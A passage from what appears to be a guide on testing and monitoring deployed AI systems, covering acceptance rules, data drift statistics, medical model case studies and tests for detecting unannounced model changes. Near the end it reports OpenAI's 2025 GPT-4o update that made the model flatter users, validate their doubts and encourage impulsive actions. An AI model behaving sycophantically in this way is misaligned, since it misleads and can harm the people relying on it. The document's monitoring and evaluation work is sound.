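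If the firm does need a language-model grader, it can have people mark a small sample of the answers and use their marks to correct the grader's overall pass rate, a method called prediction-powered inference. Suppose the grader passes 92% of 1,000 answers. Benefits officers mark a random 200 of these and pass 90%, while the grader passed 93% of the same 200. The grader's pass rate is three points too high on the sample, so the corrected estimate for all 1,000 is 89%. This estimate is uncertain partly because the correction is based on only 200 human marks.

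### An acceptance rule for the benefits assistant

A usable acceptance rule includes the number of cases, the number of runs per case, the failure limit and the confidence level. IMDA lets each organisation set its own pass mark, so the figures here are invented.

| What the council wants to know | Questions | Runs per question | The assistant passes if | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it accurate enough on average? | 400, drawn at random from real conversations | 3 | Accuracy is at least 88% | 95% |
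| Does it stay right when asked again? | The same 400 | 3 | It is right in all three runs on at least 80% of questions | 95% |
| Does it give wrong appeal deadlines? | 773 different ones | 1 | It gives at most three wrong dates | 95% that the rate is below 1% |

The assistant passes each of the first two rows only if the lower end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval meets the limit, so a small test makes passing harder. Suppose the assistant is right in all three runs on 346 questions, in two on 20, in one on 14 and in none on 20. Its average accuracy is 91%. The firm averages each question's results over the three runs, calculates the standard deviation of these 400 averages (0.25) and divides it by $\sqrt{400}$. This gives a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points without estimating $\rho$. The lower end of the interval is 88.9%, which passes. For success in all three runs, the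 estimate is 86.5% and the lower end is 83.7%, which also passes.

The deadline rule replaces the council's earlier test of 20 questions without a wrong date, which could not rule out a failure rate as high as 14%. A test of 299 questions with no wrong date would give the same assurance as the new rule with fewer questions, but it would reject many good systems. An assistant that gets one deadline in 500 wrong would pass the 299-question test only 55% of the time, compared with 93% for the new one. The new rule allows up to three wrong dates, but the firm should still find out why each one occurred.

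A script can generate the 773 deadline questions by varying the date of the decision letter and calculating the right answer. But questions that differ only in the date are close to repeats, and if the system retrieves the same page of rules for all of them, they will tend to fail together. The set also needs to cover different benefits, circumstances and kinds of decision.

The rule should also specify how to score runs that produce no answer. Mustahsan and colleagues counted timeouts as wrong answers, which suits a public service, since a resident who gets no reply has not been helped. The rule should allow only one attempt at the whole test, because an assistant with a 30% chance of passing has a 66% chance of passing at least once in three attempts. If the assistant fails, the firm should repair it and test it again on questions it has not seen.

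## Detecting changes in the data and surroundings

An acceptance test covers only the conditions at the time of the test. A year later, the lender's classifier would still give the same form the same score if nobody had retrained it. But different people may be applying by then, and an income that used to cover the repayments may no longer do so. The lender can spot a change in its applicants within weeks, but it needs much longer to find out whether its decisions have become less accurate, because it has to wait for borrowers to repay or default.

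### How an unchanged model gets worse

The inputs can change. Suppose the lender starts advertising to students, and more of its applicants have short credit histories. If the classifier was always less accurate for such people, its overall accuracy falls, even though its accuracy for each kind of applicant is unchanged. Statisticians call this covariate shift, which means that the distribution of the inputs, $P(X)$, changes but the probability of each outcome given the inputs, $P(Y \mid X)$, stays the same.

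The relation between inputs and correct outputs can also change, which researchers often call concept drift. If rents rise by a fifth, a loan applicant with a monthly income of €2,500 and few debts is more likely to default than someone with the same figures was last year. The application forms look the same as before, so comparing old forms with new ones will not reveal the change.

Users can change their behaviour too. Suppose the lender's branch staff realise that the classifier treats home-improvement loans more favourably and start suggesting that answer to applicants. The inputs change because more forms now give home improvement as the purpose. The answer also no longer indicates a careful homeowner, so the relation between inputs and defaults changes as well. Similarly, *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) notes that clinicians and the public keep adapting their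 prompts and expectations as they gain experience with a language model.

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, doubt that such categories help much in deciding when to raise an alarm. Real shifts often fit more than one category. In an epidemic, the number of people with a disease changes, and its symptoms may change too as the virus mutates. A shift can also be harmless, as the arrival of students would be if the classifier were just as accurate for them. Podkopaev and Ramdas therefore call a shift harmful if it raises the model's error rate by more than a stated tolerance, and benign otherwise. This division is more useful to the lender, but applying it requires knowing which decisions were wrong.

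### The monitoring loop

Monitoring starts from reference data that represent normal conditions, such as the applications in the acceptance test. The lender compares them with live data, such as last month's applications, and calculates a statistic that measures the difference. If the statistic passes a limit, the software raises an alarm, and someone diagnoses the cause and chooses an action. The process then repeats with the next month's data.

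A person usually has to diagnose an alarm, because the same alarm can have very different causes. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a credit model that treats more than two credit enquiries in two months as a sign of high risk. If a new credit provider enters the market and checks everyone's file for marketing purposes, every potential customer has an extra enquiry and looks riskier, although nobody's finances have changed.

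A lender in this position could fix the problem by leaving marketing checks out of the count. Retraining the model would be slower and probably less effective, because it would have hardly any repayment records from after the change to learn from. Other alarms may require repairing a data feed, retraining, or sending some applications to a human underwriter. The lender may also have to check whether the change requires a new legal assessment. Retraining after every alarm would be a mistake. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review of methods for medical AI, warns that excessive retraining can make a model unstable, while updating it too rarely lets its performance decay.

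### The population stability index

Lenders most often measure changes in their applicants with the population stability index (PSI). The lender first divides a field, such as length of credit history, into $k$ groups. If group $j$ makes up a share $q_j$ of the reference data and $P_j$ of the live data, the index is

$$\text{PSI} = \sum_{j=1}^{k} (P_j - q_j)\,\ln\!\left(\frac{P_j}{q_j}\right).$$

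It is zero if the shares are identical and grows as they differ more. By the usual rule of thumb, a value below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 means a small change, and anything higher means a substantial one.

Suppose the reference applicants fall into four equal groups by length of credit history, and their shares in the live data are 35, 25, 22 and 18%. The accuracy figures in the table are also invented.

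| Credit history | Reference share | Live share | Contribution to PSI | Accuracy at acceptance | Accuracy now |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 25% | 35% | 0.034 | 83% | 75% |
| Fairly short | 25% | 25% | 0 | 91% | 91% |
| Fairly long | 25% | 22% | 0.004 | 94% | 94% |
| Longest | 25% | 18% | 0.023 | 96% | 96% |
| All applicants | 100% | 100% | about 0.06 | 91% | 87% |

The index stays below 0.1, so there is no alarm, but accuracy has fallen by four points, more than the lender's three-point tolerance. The change in the mix of applicants accounts for only 1.2 points of the drop. The other 2.8 points come from lower accuracy among people with short histories, perhaps because their rents have risen. Comparing credit histories could not have revealed this decline in accuracy.

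The rule of thumb also does not account for sample size. If nothing has changed and the reference shares are fixed, the index for four groups exceeds about $7.8/m$ in 5% of samples of $m$ applications. With 2,000 applications, this threshold is 0.004, so a value of 0.06 almost certainly indicates a real change. With 60 applications a month, the index would exceed 0.1 by chance about one month in nine.

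Small changes can add up unnoticed when a lender compares each quarter's data only with the previous quarter's. If the same shift happens gradually, at 2.5 points a quarter for the first group, and continues for two years, the shares end at 45, 25, 19 and 11%. The index then reaches 0.25 compared with the original data, but each quarterly comparison gives only about 0.004 and never raises an alarm.

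du Pisanie and colleagues propose an alternative based on effect sizes, which divides the change in each group's share by that share's standard deviation for a single applicant and takes a weighted average. They treat a value above 0.1 as practically significant. For the shift in the table it comes to 0.12, so the same applicants pass under one rule and fail under the other. Neither limit is derived from any effect on lending decisions, so the lender should treat both as prompts to investigate.

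### Two-sample tests

Tests that ask whether two sets of data come from the same distribution are called two-sample tests. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test uses the largest gap between the cumulative distributions,

$$D = \max_x \left|F_{\text{live}}(x) - F_{\text{ref}}(x)\right|,$$

where $F(x)$ is the share of applications with a value of at most $x$. In the example, the cumulative live shares are 35, 60, 82 and 100%, against 25, 50, 75 and 100% in the reference data, so $D$ is 0.10. With 2,000 live applications and a fixed reference, chance alone would produce a gap above 0.03 at most about 5% of the time. This test therefore does raise an alarm.

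With enough data, the test flags almost any change, however small. Du Pisanie and colleagues imagine a bank whose customers were half men and half women when it built its model. In a later sample of 100,000 customers, 50.5% are men. The test rejects stability with a p-value of 0.15%, meaning that if the split were still even, a gap this large would occur in about one in 700 samples. But a change of half a percentage point is too small to justify rebuilding the model. The test also needs values that have an order, so it does not suit a field such as whether someone applied online, by phone or in a branch.

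Both measures are normally applied to one field at a time, so they can miss a change in how fields combine. Suppose half the reference applicants have a low income and want a small loan, while the other half have a high income and want a large one. In the live data, the low earners want the large loans and the high earners want the small ones. The distribution of each field is unchanged, so the PSI and $D$ are zero for both, but the lender's risk is very different.

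Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) can detect this because it compares whole applications. It relies on a function $k$ that measures how similar two applications are, often $k(a,b) = e^{-\lVert a-b\rVert^2/2}$, which is 1 for identical applications and approaches 0 as they become more different. The squared discrepancy is

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \mathrm{E}[k(x,x')] + \mathrm{E}[k(y,y')] - 2\,\mathrm{E}[k(x,y)],$$

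where $x$ and $x'$ are random reference applications and $y$ and $y'$ random live ones. If both sets have the same distribution, applications are as similar between the sets as within them, and the result is zero. In the example, with low and small coded as 0 and high and large as 1, the average similarity is 0.684 within each set and 0.607 between them, so $\text{MMD}^2$ is about 0.15.

To check whether a value is larger than chance would produce, the lender can pool the two sets, split them at random many times and recalculate the discrepancy for each split. The council could use the same test on the benefits assistant's questions, once software has converted each question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A high value would show that residents are asking about different things, perhaps because of a newly announced benefit, but somebody would still have to read the questions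 to find out what had changed.

### Correct answers that arrive late

The direct way to detect a harmful change is to measure accuracy on live cases. In lending, a common definition of default, described by du Pisanie and colleagues, is three missed payments within 12 months, so a lender has to wait a year to learn all the outcomes for a group of loans. A lender that retrains its classifier every quarter will have replaced it several times by then. Finding a fault in the old version may still be useful, since the newer versions probably share some of it, but it comes too late for the people the old version assessed.

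Using outcomes as they arrive creates a bias. Suppose the lender makes 10,000 loans in January. By June it knows that 200 borrowers have defaulted, but it cannot yet count any of the others as having repaid. Every approval with a known outcome therefore looks like a mistake.

The lender can avoid this by comparing groups of loans at the same age. If 120 of the 10,000 loans from the previous January had defaulted by June of that year, the rise to 200 is too large to be chance, and the lender gets its warning six months early. It still would not know whether the classifier had become worse at telling applicants apart or defaults had risen for everyone.

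A stable average can hide a failure in one group of applicants. Checking each group separately can reveal it, but this takes even longer because small groups need more time to produce enough outcomes.

When a resident asks the benefits assistant a question, a correct answer already exists, but nobody knows whether the assistant gave it until a benefits officer checks. The delay depends on how much of the officers' time the council is willing to give to checking.

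### Decisions that change the evidence

Wrongful refusals can leave the lender's default rate unchanged, because the lender has no repayment records for the people it refuses. Suppose the lender approves 700 of 1,000 applicants and 35 of them default, a rate of 5%. The classifier then starts to wrongly refuse reliable self-employed people. The lender now approves 640 applicants, of whom 32 default. The default rate is still 5%, so the lender sees no problem, although 60 people have been refused loans they would probably have repaid. Retraining on these records could set off the kind of feedback loop that Article 15 of the AI Act addresses.

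One remedy is to approve, at random, a small share of the applicants the lender would otherwise refuse. If it would refuse 12,000 people a year, it could approve one in 20 of them, or 600. If 360 of those repaid, the lender could estimate that about 60% of the whole group would repay, give or take four percentage points. But the other 240 would default, which harms them as well as the lender. Limiting the experiment to small loans and to people just below the cut-off would reduce the harm, but the lender would then learn little about applicants further below it.

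In medicine, a prediction can lead clinicians to prevent the outcome it predicts. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) calls such responses "confounding medical interventions". Suppose a model flags 100 patients, 30 of whom would deteriorate without treatment, and doctors treat them all and prevent 20 of the 30 from deteriorating. The records show that only ten deteriorated, so the model appears to have been right 10% of the time instead of 30%, and more effective treatment would lower that figure further. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* makes the same point about using prognostic models in general, since the developers derived the predictions from patients whose doctors did not have the model.

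The feedback loop can also make a model look better than it is. If an alert leads a doctor to order tests, and the hospital's records define the disease partly by those tests, the alert itself makes the records more likely to show the disease. A hospital that monitors the accuracy of its alerts therefore has to work out whether its own loop makes the model look better or worse than it is.

### False alarms from repeated looks

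A test at the 5% level raises a false alarm one time in 20 when nothing has changed. Over 12 independent monthly tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is $1-0.95^{12}$, or 46%. A lender that tests 15 independent fields every month has a 54% chance of at least one false alarm each time, and its staff will soon stop investigating the alarms.

Testing the accumulated data repeatedly causes the same problem. Podkopaev and Ramdas simulated an ordinary statistical bound with a 10% error rate. The bound kept to that rate when they checked it once, at a sample size fixed in advance, but when they rechecked it as data came in, up to 1,000 observations, the false-alarm rate soon rose above 10%. Making each check stricter solves this, but real problems then take longer to detect. For example, under one standard correction, a total error rate of 5% leaves about 0.02% for the twelfth check.

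Podkopaev and Ramdas instead use a sequential test, which allows for repeated looks from the start. The tester first chooses a tolerance $\varepsilon$ and a limit $\delta$ on the probability of ever raising a false alarm. From test data collected before release, the tester calculates an upper bound $U$ on the model's original error rate. As correct answers for live cases arrive, the tester keeps updating a lower bound $L_t$ on the live error rate and raises an alarm as soon as

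$$L_t > U + \varepsilon.$$

The lower bound is "time-uniform", meaning it holds at every sample size at once with the stated probability. An ordinary bound holds only at one sample size chosen beforehand. The time-uniform bound is somewhat looser, but the lender can check it after every repayment record without increasing the risk of a false alarm. If $U$ and $L_t$ each have an error probability of $\delta/2$, the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most $\delta$. The method treats the model as a black box and assumes nothing about the kind of shift.

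Suppose the classifier was wrong on 9% of its test cases, $U$ is 10.5% and the tolerance is three points, so the alarm line is 13.5%. If the live error rate is 15%, the lower bound might be 13.0% after 3,000 outcomes and 13.6% after 6,000, when the alarm goes off. But if the true rate rises from 9% to 13%, the increase exceeds the tolerance and the lender is still unlikely ever to get an alarm, no matter how many outcomes it collects. The alarm line is above 12% because the original error rate is uncertain, and only a larger test set before release would narrow that gap. The lender can instead use a fixed limit such as 12%, which the method also allows.

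The test tracks the average error rate since monitoring began, so when conditions drift, a low error rate early on can hide a higher one later. If the classifier is wrong 9% of the time for a year and 18% of the time after that, the average takes six more months to reach 12%, even before allowing for uncertainty. Starting a new test every month avoids this, but gives a weaker guarantee. With $\delta$ at 5%, false alarms would be at least 20 months apart on average. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) shows that for one such scheme, the expected delay in detecting a change is shorter when the error rate rises more.

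In one experiment, Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a small neural network on clean images of handwritten digits and then tested it on altered ones. Only moving the digits to a different position consistently triggered the alarm, though this was arguably the mildest alteration to a human eye. In another experiment, which used photographs, only the heaviest of three levels of fog consistently triggered it. This is good evidence that the method can tell harmful shifts from benign ones, and that people are poor at guessing which are which. But the test had the correct labels immediately, whereas the lender would wait a year for them. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) uses prediction-powered inference, which combines a few human labels with many automatic ones. That could help the council more than the lender, because benefits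 officers can mark answers whenever they have time, but the lender has to wait to see who defaults.

### Five years of a veterans' health score

The US Veterans Health Administration uses a risk score to identify patients who are likely to be admitted to hospital or die within 90 days. Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, recalculated the score for more than five million veterans a year from 2016 to 2020, using the same coefficients throughout. They compared the scores with what happened to the patients.

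The score's accuracy was 89.9% in both the first and the last year. But among the tenth of patients with the highest scores, the share who were admitted or died fell from 18.3% to 14.3%. By the last year, the drift amounted to an estimated 18,288 additional patients wrongly flagged as high risk. Anyone who monitored only accuracy would have missed this, because the great majority of patients were never at high risk and the score was right about most of them.

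Most of the fall in the share of correct flags happened because hospital admissions and deaths became rarer during the COVID-19 pandemic, dropping from 3.8% of patients to 3.0%. The score still flagged the highest-scoring tenth of patients. Even if it had still flagged the same proportion of the patients who were admitted or died, the share of correct flags would have dropped to about 14.4%. The score ranked patients almost as well as before.

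Kolla and colleagues also found that nineteen inputs had shifted noticeably, mostly after the pandemic began, including the number of office visits and the use of telehealth. Retraining the model without the variables linked to drift did not reduce the drift. An input monitor would thus have raised an alarm at roughly the right time, but removing the inputs it flagged would not have helped.

They advise recalibrating for small, frequent shifts, by adjusting the outputs without changing the weights on the inputs, and retraining for large, lasting ones. Ordinary recalibration would not help with this score because it keeps patients in the same order, so the top tenth would still contain the same people. The study looked back at old records, so it does not show how quickly live monitoring would have found the problem.

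### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018, Epic Systems, which sells record-keeping software to US hospitals, released a model that warns staff which patients may develop sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model, and many presumably relied on Epic's own figures for how well it worked.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) evaluated Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan in 2018 and 2019. The model's AUROC was 0.63, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. According to Jercich, in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis and raised alerts on 18% of all patients. Only 12%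 of the patients with an alert had sepsis.

Epic's sepsis model was probably weak at Michigan from the start, although people sometimes cite the case as an example of drift. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, co-author Karandeep Singh attributes the gap between claimed and measured accuracy to how Epic had defined sepsis. Epic used billing codes, which vary between hospitals, and dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, so the model learned to predict cases that doctors had already recognised. Comparing Michigan's 2019 results with its 2018 results might therefore have shown no decline. A local test using the hospital's own definition of sepsis, before anyone relied on the alerts, would have exposed the weakness.

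Epic replied that the researchers had chosen a low alert threshold, suited to a team that wants to check many patients, and that hospitals need to tune the threshold to their own needs. This is a fair point about the number of alerts, but it does not explain the AUROC, which does not depend on any threshold.

Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, compared alerts in the weeks before and after each health system's first COVID-19 case. The number of patients fell by 35%, but daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363. Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020 after nurses complained about the number. Some of the increase was to be expected, because hospitals had cancelled routine operations and the remaining patients were sicker. The study did not measure accuracy, so it can't show whether the extra alerts were wrong. It does show that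 counting alerts is an easy way to get early warning of a change without knowing which patients had sepsis, and that staff may notice a problem before it is found in any statistic.

Later work supported the doubts about the first version. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that the model did no better than a coin toss when researchers used only data from before patients received treatment or tests.

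Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, and hospitals can tune it on their own records. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. Its AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92, and it outperformed the first version at every site. But when the alert threshold was set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of the flagged patients had sepsis. That threshold was a score of 14 at one site and 37 at another, so a hospital that copied a different hospital's threshold could miss many cases or get too many alerts.

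The new figures may slightly overstate performance, because the study counted a patient as having sepsis only if a clinician had ordered cultures and antibiotics, and an alert can prompt both. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this but note that the recorded rate of sepsis did not rise after the new version was introduced. Epic said in August 2025 that more than 100 organisations were still using the first version.

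### What practitioners told NIST

Only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration include a plan for this kind of checking, according to a review cited in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025). Dolin, Li and colleagues want organisations to run separate statistical tests for changes in the data and for losses of performance, which would have suited the veterans' score well.

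NIST's report AI 800-4, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, March 2026), looks at the problem across all sectors. It draws on three workshops, held in 2025 with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies, and on a review of 87 papers. Two reviewers sorted the participants' comments by theme, which produced six categories of monitoring. The right-hand column applies these categories to the benefits assistant.

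| Category | NIST's question | What the council could monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | The share of correct verdicts |
| Operational | Is the service consistent across its infrastructure? | Response times and failed searches of the rule store |
| Human factors | Is it transparent to people and of high quality? | Whether residents understand the answers |
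| Security | Is it secure against attacks and misuse? | Attempts to get round the filter |
| Compliance | Does it follow the relevant rules? | Whether logs are complete and deleted on time |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Whether fewer eligible people claim benefits |

Participants repeatedly said they lacked trusted standards for monitoring. One complained, "It's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how." Detecting drift and finding reliable correct answers were among the main difficulties in the functionality category. Other difficulties included logs scattered across different computers, little sharing of information about incidents, the cost of monitoring, and a shortage of research on how people and AI systems influence each other over time. Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the literature, which may mean researchers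 are neglecting a problem practitioners already have.

The report collects opinions, so it can't show how common or serious each difficulty is. It also doesn't recommend any limits or how often to check, which NIST lists among the open questions. It is most useful as a list of things an organisation may have forgotten to monitor.

Participants also wanted performance baselines and limits on how far a system may deviate from them. The council already has a baseline in the assistant's acceptance test score of 91%. If benefits officers mark 50 random conversations a week, after a month they can estimate the assistant's accuracy to within about four percentage points. That is enough to detect a fall to 80%, but confirming a fall to 89% would take many months.

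## Detecting changes in the model itself

If the assistant's accuracy falls from 91% to 80%, residents may be asking harder questions, or the assistant may have changed. A change in the assistant should be easier to find because somebody made it on a particular day, but that person often works for another company and may not have told anyone.

| What changes | Example | Who can see it directly |
|---|---|---|
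| Parameters, through retraining | The lender retrains its classifier on the latest repayment records | The lender |
| Model version | The supplier replaces the assistant's language model with a newer one | The supplier, and the firm if the version name changes |
| Prompt | The firm tells the assistant to keep its answers short | The firm |
| Tool or data source | The firm adds a benefits calculator | The firm, and the council if it notices the new feature |
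| Serving software or hardware | The supplier stores each parameter with fewer bits to save memory (quantization) | The supplier |

The council might not hear about any changes to its assistant. Its contract can require the firm to report them, but the firm can't report changes that the supplier doesn't disclose. When the serving software changes, the firm and the council can only infer it from the assistant's answers.

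### Comparing versions case by case

A regression check runs the old and new versions on the same fixed cases and compares the results case by case. It lists the lost cases, which the old version got right and the new one gets wrong, and the gained cases, where the reverse is true.

Suppose the supplier announces a new language model and the firm tests it on 1,000 questions. The old and new models both answer the same 910 correctly. The new model also corrects 40 of the old one's errors but makes 40 new ones. Average accuracy is unchanged, but 40 residents who would have had the right answer last week would now get a wrong one.

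The update also helps 40 other people, but this offsets the harm only if the lost and gained questions matter equally, which an average can't show. If 24 of the 40 lost questions concern disability benefits, which make up a tenth of the test, the update has damaged one subject in particular. The benefits officers also know the old version's mistakes and may have put warnings on the website, but nobody knows about the new mistakes yet.

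Some of the 40 losses will be due to chance, because the assistant's answers vary between runs. The firm can measure this variation by running the old version twice. If those two runs differ on 50 questions, 25 in each direction, roughly 25 of the 40 losses might have appeared without any update. The firm should ask each lost question another ten times on both versions. It should leave out the original runs, because it picked these questions for being right in one run and wrong in the other. If the old version gets a question right all ten times and the new version never does, the loss is real.

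The firm could then accept an update only if average accuracy holds up, at most 1% of the questions are real losses, and none of those losses involves an appeal deadline.

The lender can run the same check, without the repeated runs, before each retrained classifier goes live. It must keep the test applications out of the retraining data, or it will be testing the new version on outcomes used to train it. It can also run the old and new versions on this week's applications and count the decisions that differ, without waiting a year to learn who repaid.

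### The dispute over GPT-4

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), the best-known comparison of two model versions, tested OpenAI's March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-4 on eight tasks. GPT-4 correctly identified whether a number was prime 84.0% of the time in March and 51.1% in June, while the older GPT-3.5 improved from 49.6% to 76.2%. The paper also measured "mismatch", the share of questions on which two versions give different final answers. GPT-4's mismatch on another arithmetic task was 67.6%.

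Many readers took the study as proof that GPT-4 had become less capable. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) objected that the study confused capability (what a model can do) with behaviour (what it does in response to a particular prompt). The first version of the study had used 500 numbers, all prime. Narayanan and Kapoor tried 500 composite (non-prime) numbers and found that the March version almost always guessed "prime" and the June version "composite". A model that always answers "composite" scores 0% on primes and 100% on composites, whatever its mathematical ability.

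The figures above come from the revised study, which uses 500 primes and 500 composites. Answering "prime" every time would score only 50% on this set, so it can't explain the March version's 84%. Both this result and Narayanan and Kapoor's may still be right. Narayanan and Kapoor left out composites with a factor below 30, which make up roughly 95% of the composites in the tested range. The March version could apparently recognise easy composites, such as even numbers, and may have guessed at the hard ones.

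Even the revised study does not show that GPT-4 had lost an ability. When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, the March version wrote 638 characters on average and the June version wrote about four. Without that request, the March version scored 59.6% and the June version 51.0%, so the missing reasoning accounts for about 24 of the 33 points lost. A different prompt might have restored the reasoning. Zou, one of the study's authors, said in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that it was very difficult to tell in general whether the models were getting better or worse.

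Narayanan and Kapoor seem right about ability, but they accept that a change in behaviour can hurt users just as much. In the programming task, the June version lost marks for adding ordinary text around its code. This doesn't show that it was worse at programming, but the added text would break any software that runs the output directly. The distinction matters to the firm because it determines the repair. The firm can reword the instructions and retry the questions that the old model got right and the new one got wrong. If the right answers return, it can keep the new model and change the prompt. Otherwise, it probably needs a different model.

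### Testing which model is behind the name

For a regression check, benefits officers have to write questions with known answers. Testing only whether a model's outputs still follow the same distribution as before takes less work, so it can be done every day or every hour.

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compared commercial services with reference copies of their models by having both continue 25 snippets of Wikipedia text, about ten times each. The test used maximum mean discrepancy and treated two continuations as similar if they had the same characters in the same positions. In simulations with quantized and watermarked models (a watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in the text), the test compared tokens instead of characters, and its median power, the probability of detecting a real change, was 77.4%. The test was weaker on characters than on tokens, and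 much weaker when the only change was from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers.

In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 services that offered Meta's open-weight Llama models. Eleven differed from the models Meta had published, including all of Perplexity's, one of which was about as far from the original as a different company's model would have been. A service that differs from the original is not necessarily worse, however. On programming tasks, the distance between two services was only moderately correlated with the gap in their accuracy. Liang, one of the researchers, co-founded Together AI, whose services all passed the test, but the group discloses this and has published its code.

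Later methods need far less text. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send the letter "x" and ask for one token back, along with log probabilities (the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to its most likely tokens). These vary slightly between requests, so the test compares averages. It could detect a single step of further training. But only 23% of the services that responded on OpenRouter, a gateway to many suppliers, return log probabilities.

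Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, need only the reply itself. They search for prompts on which two tokens are almost tied for first place. If the scores of those two tokens differ by $\delta$ and the others are far behind, the model picks the leading one with probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\delta/T}},$$

where $T$ is the temperature. Suppose $T$ is 0.01. With an exact tie, each token appears half the time. If a tiny update moves the gap to 0.05, the leading token appears 99.3% of the time, which a few requests will usually reveal. On an ordinary prompt with a gap of 2, the same update changes nothing visible. Near-ties make past answers hard to reproduce, but they also make changes easy to detect. Chauvin and colleagues found suitable prompts for 78% of the 131 services they searched.

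*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect resellers that secretly substitute a cheaper model. The tester asks a service to choose from a short list, such as numbers or colours, and repeats the question many times. Models differ in how often they choose each option, so the frequencies work as a fingerprint, which the tester compares with the frequencies in stored replies from the official service. The experiments covered 16 models, including versions of GPT-6 and Claude 5.5.

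| Method | What the tester collects | Detection | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model equality testing (2024) | About 10 continuations of each of 25 texts | Median power of 77.4%; AUROC of 0.670 on a later set of smaller changes | Under $1 per audit, or $146 a year if run hourly |
| Log-probability tracking (2025) | Log probabilities for one token | AUROC of 0.915 on the same smaller changes | $0.14 a year, hourly |
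| Nearly tied prompts (2026) | 3 replies to each of 5 prompts | AUROC of 0.90 on a similar set | $2.20 a year, hourly |
| Choice fingerprints (2026) | 50 replies to each of 5 prompts | Over 99.5% correct decisions for each of four models | $0.003 to $0.048 per audit |

The 99.5% is less impressive than it looks because, for each model, it averages the results for 15 substitutes and only one honest service. A test that caught every substitute but wrongly flagged the honest service 8% of the time would still reach 99.5%. Miao and colleagues aim for a false-alarm rate of 5%. At that rate, a firm that tested daily would get about 18 false alarms a year, so it should repeat the test before complaining to its supplier.

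Monitoring of real services suggests that unannounced changes are common. In 2025, Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 services for more than four months and flagged 37 suspected changes, none of them at OpenAI. They had asked four suppliers about earlier suspected changes. Two did not reply and two declined to give details, though one of these, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly. In the 2026 study, Chauvin and colleagues found lasting changes in eight of 53 services within 23 days. According to Together AI's public changelog, one of these occurred because the company had redirected requests for a Mistral model to an entirely different model. Most of the other suspected changes are unconfirmed.

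The firm can send such probes to its supplier, but the council can reach the model only through the website, where the filter would block a request to pick a colour. The tests also cannot distinguish a swapped model from a new system prompt or new serving software. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), a study of resold access to models, warns that passing a model equality test does not certify faithful serving, because the test covers only the samples collected. A dishonest reseller could recognise the probes and send only those to the real model.

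### Faults that the companies' own tests missed

Suppliers can see every change they make to a model, but they still miss some of the effects. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

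OpenAI's test scores for the GPT-4o update looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt "slightly off", but the release process had no test for sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update. It did not announce the update beforehand because it expected the effect to be subtle. OpenAI edited the system prompt late on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day. A regular user could have used three different configurations within a week, all called GPT-4o.

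A regression check detects declines only in the qualities it measures. User approval was a particularly poor measure in this case because the model's fault was telling people what they wanted to hear. OpenAI has since added sycophancy tests and promised to let testers' doubts block a release.

Answers can also get worse when the model has not changed. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes faults in the software that served its Claude models in August and September 2025. The first fault initially sent 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. A routine change on 29 August increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour. Another fault occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and a third could remove the most probable token from consideration.

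Anthropic's benchmarks did not show the decline that users reported, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy controls also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong, and reports conflicted because many users noticed no decline.

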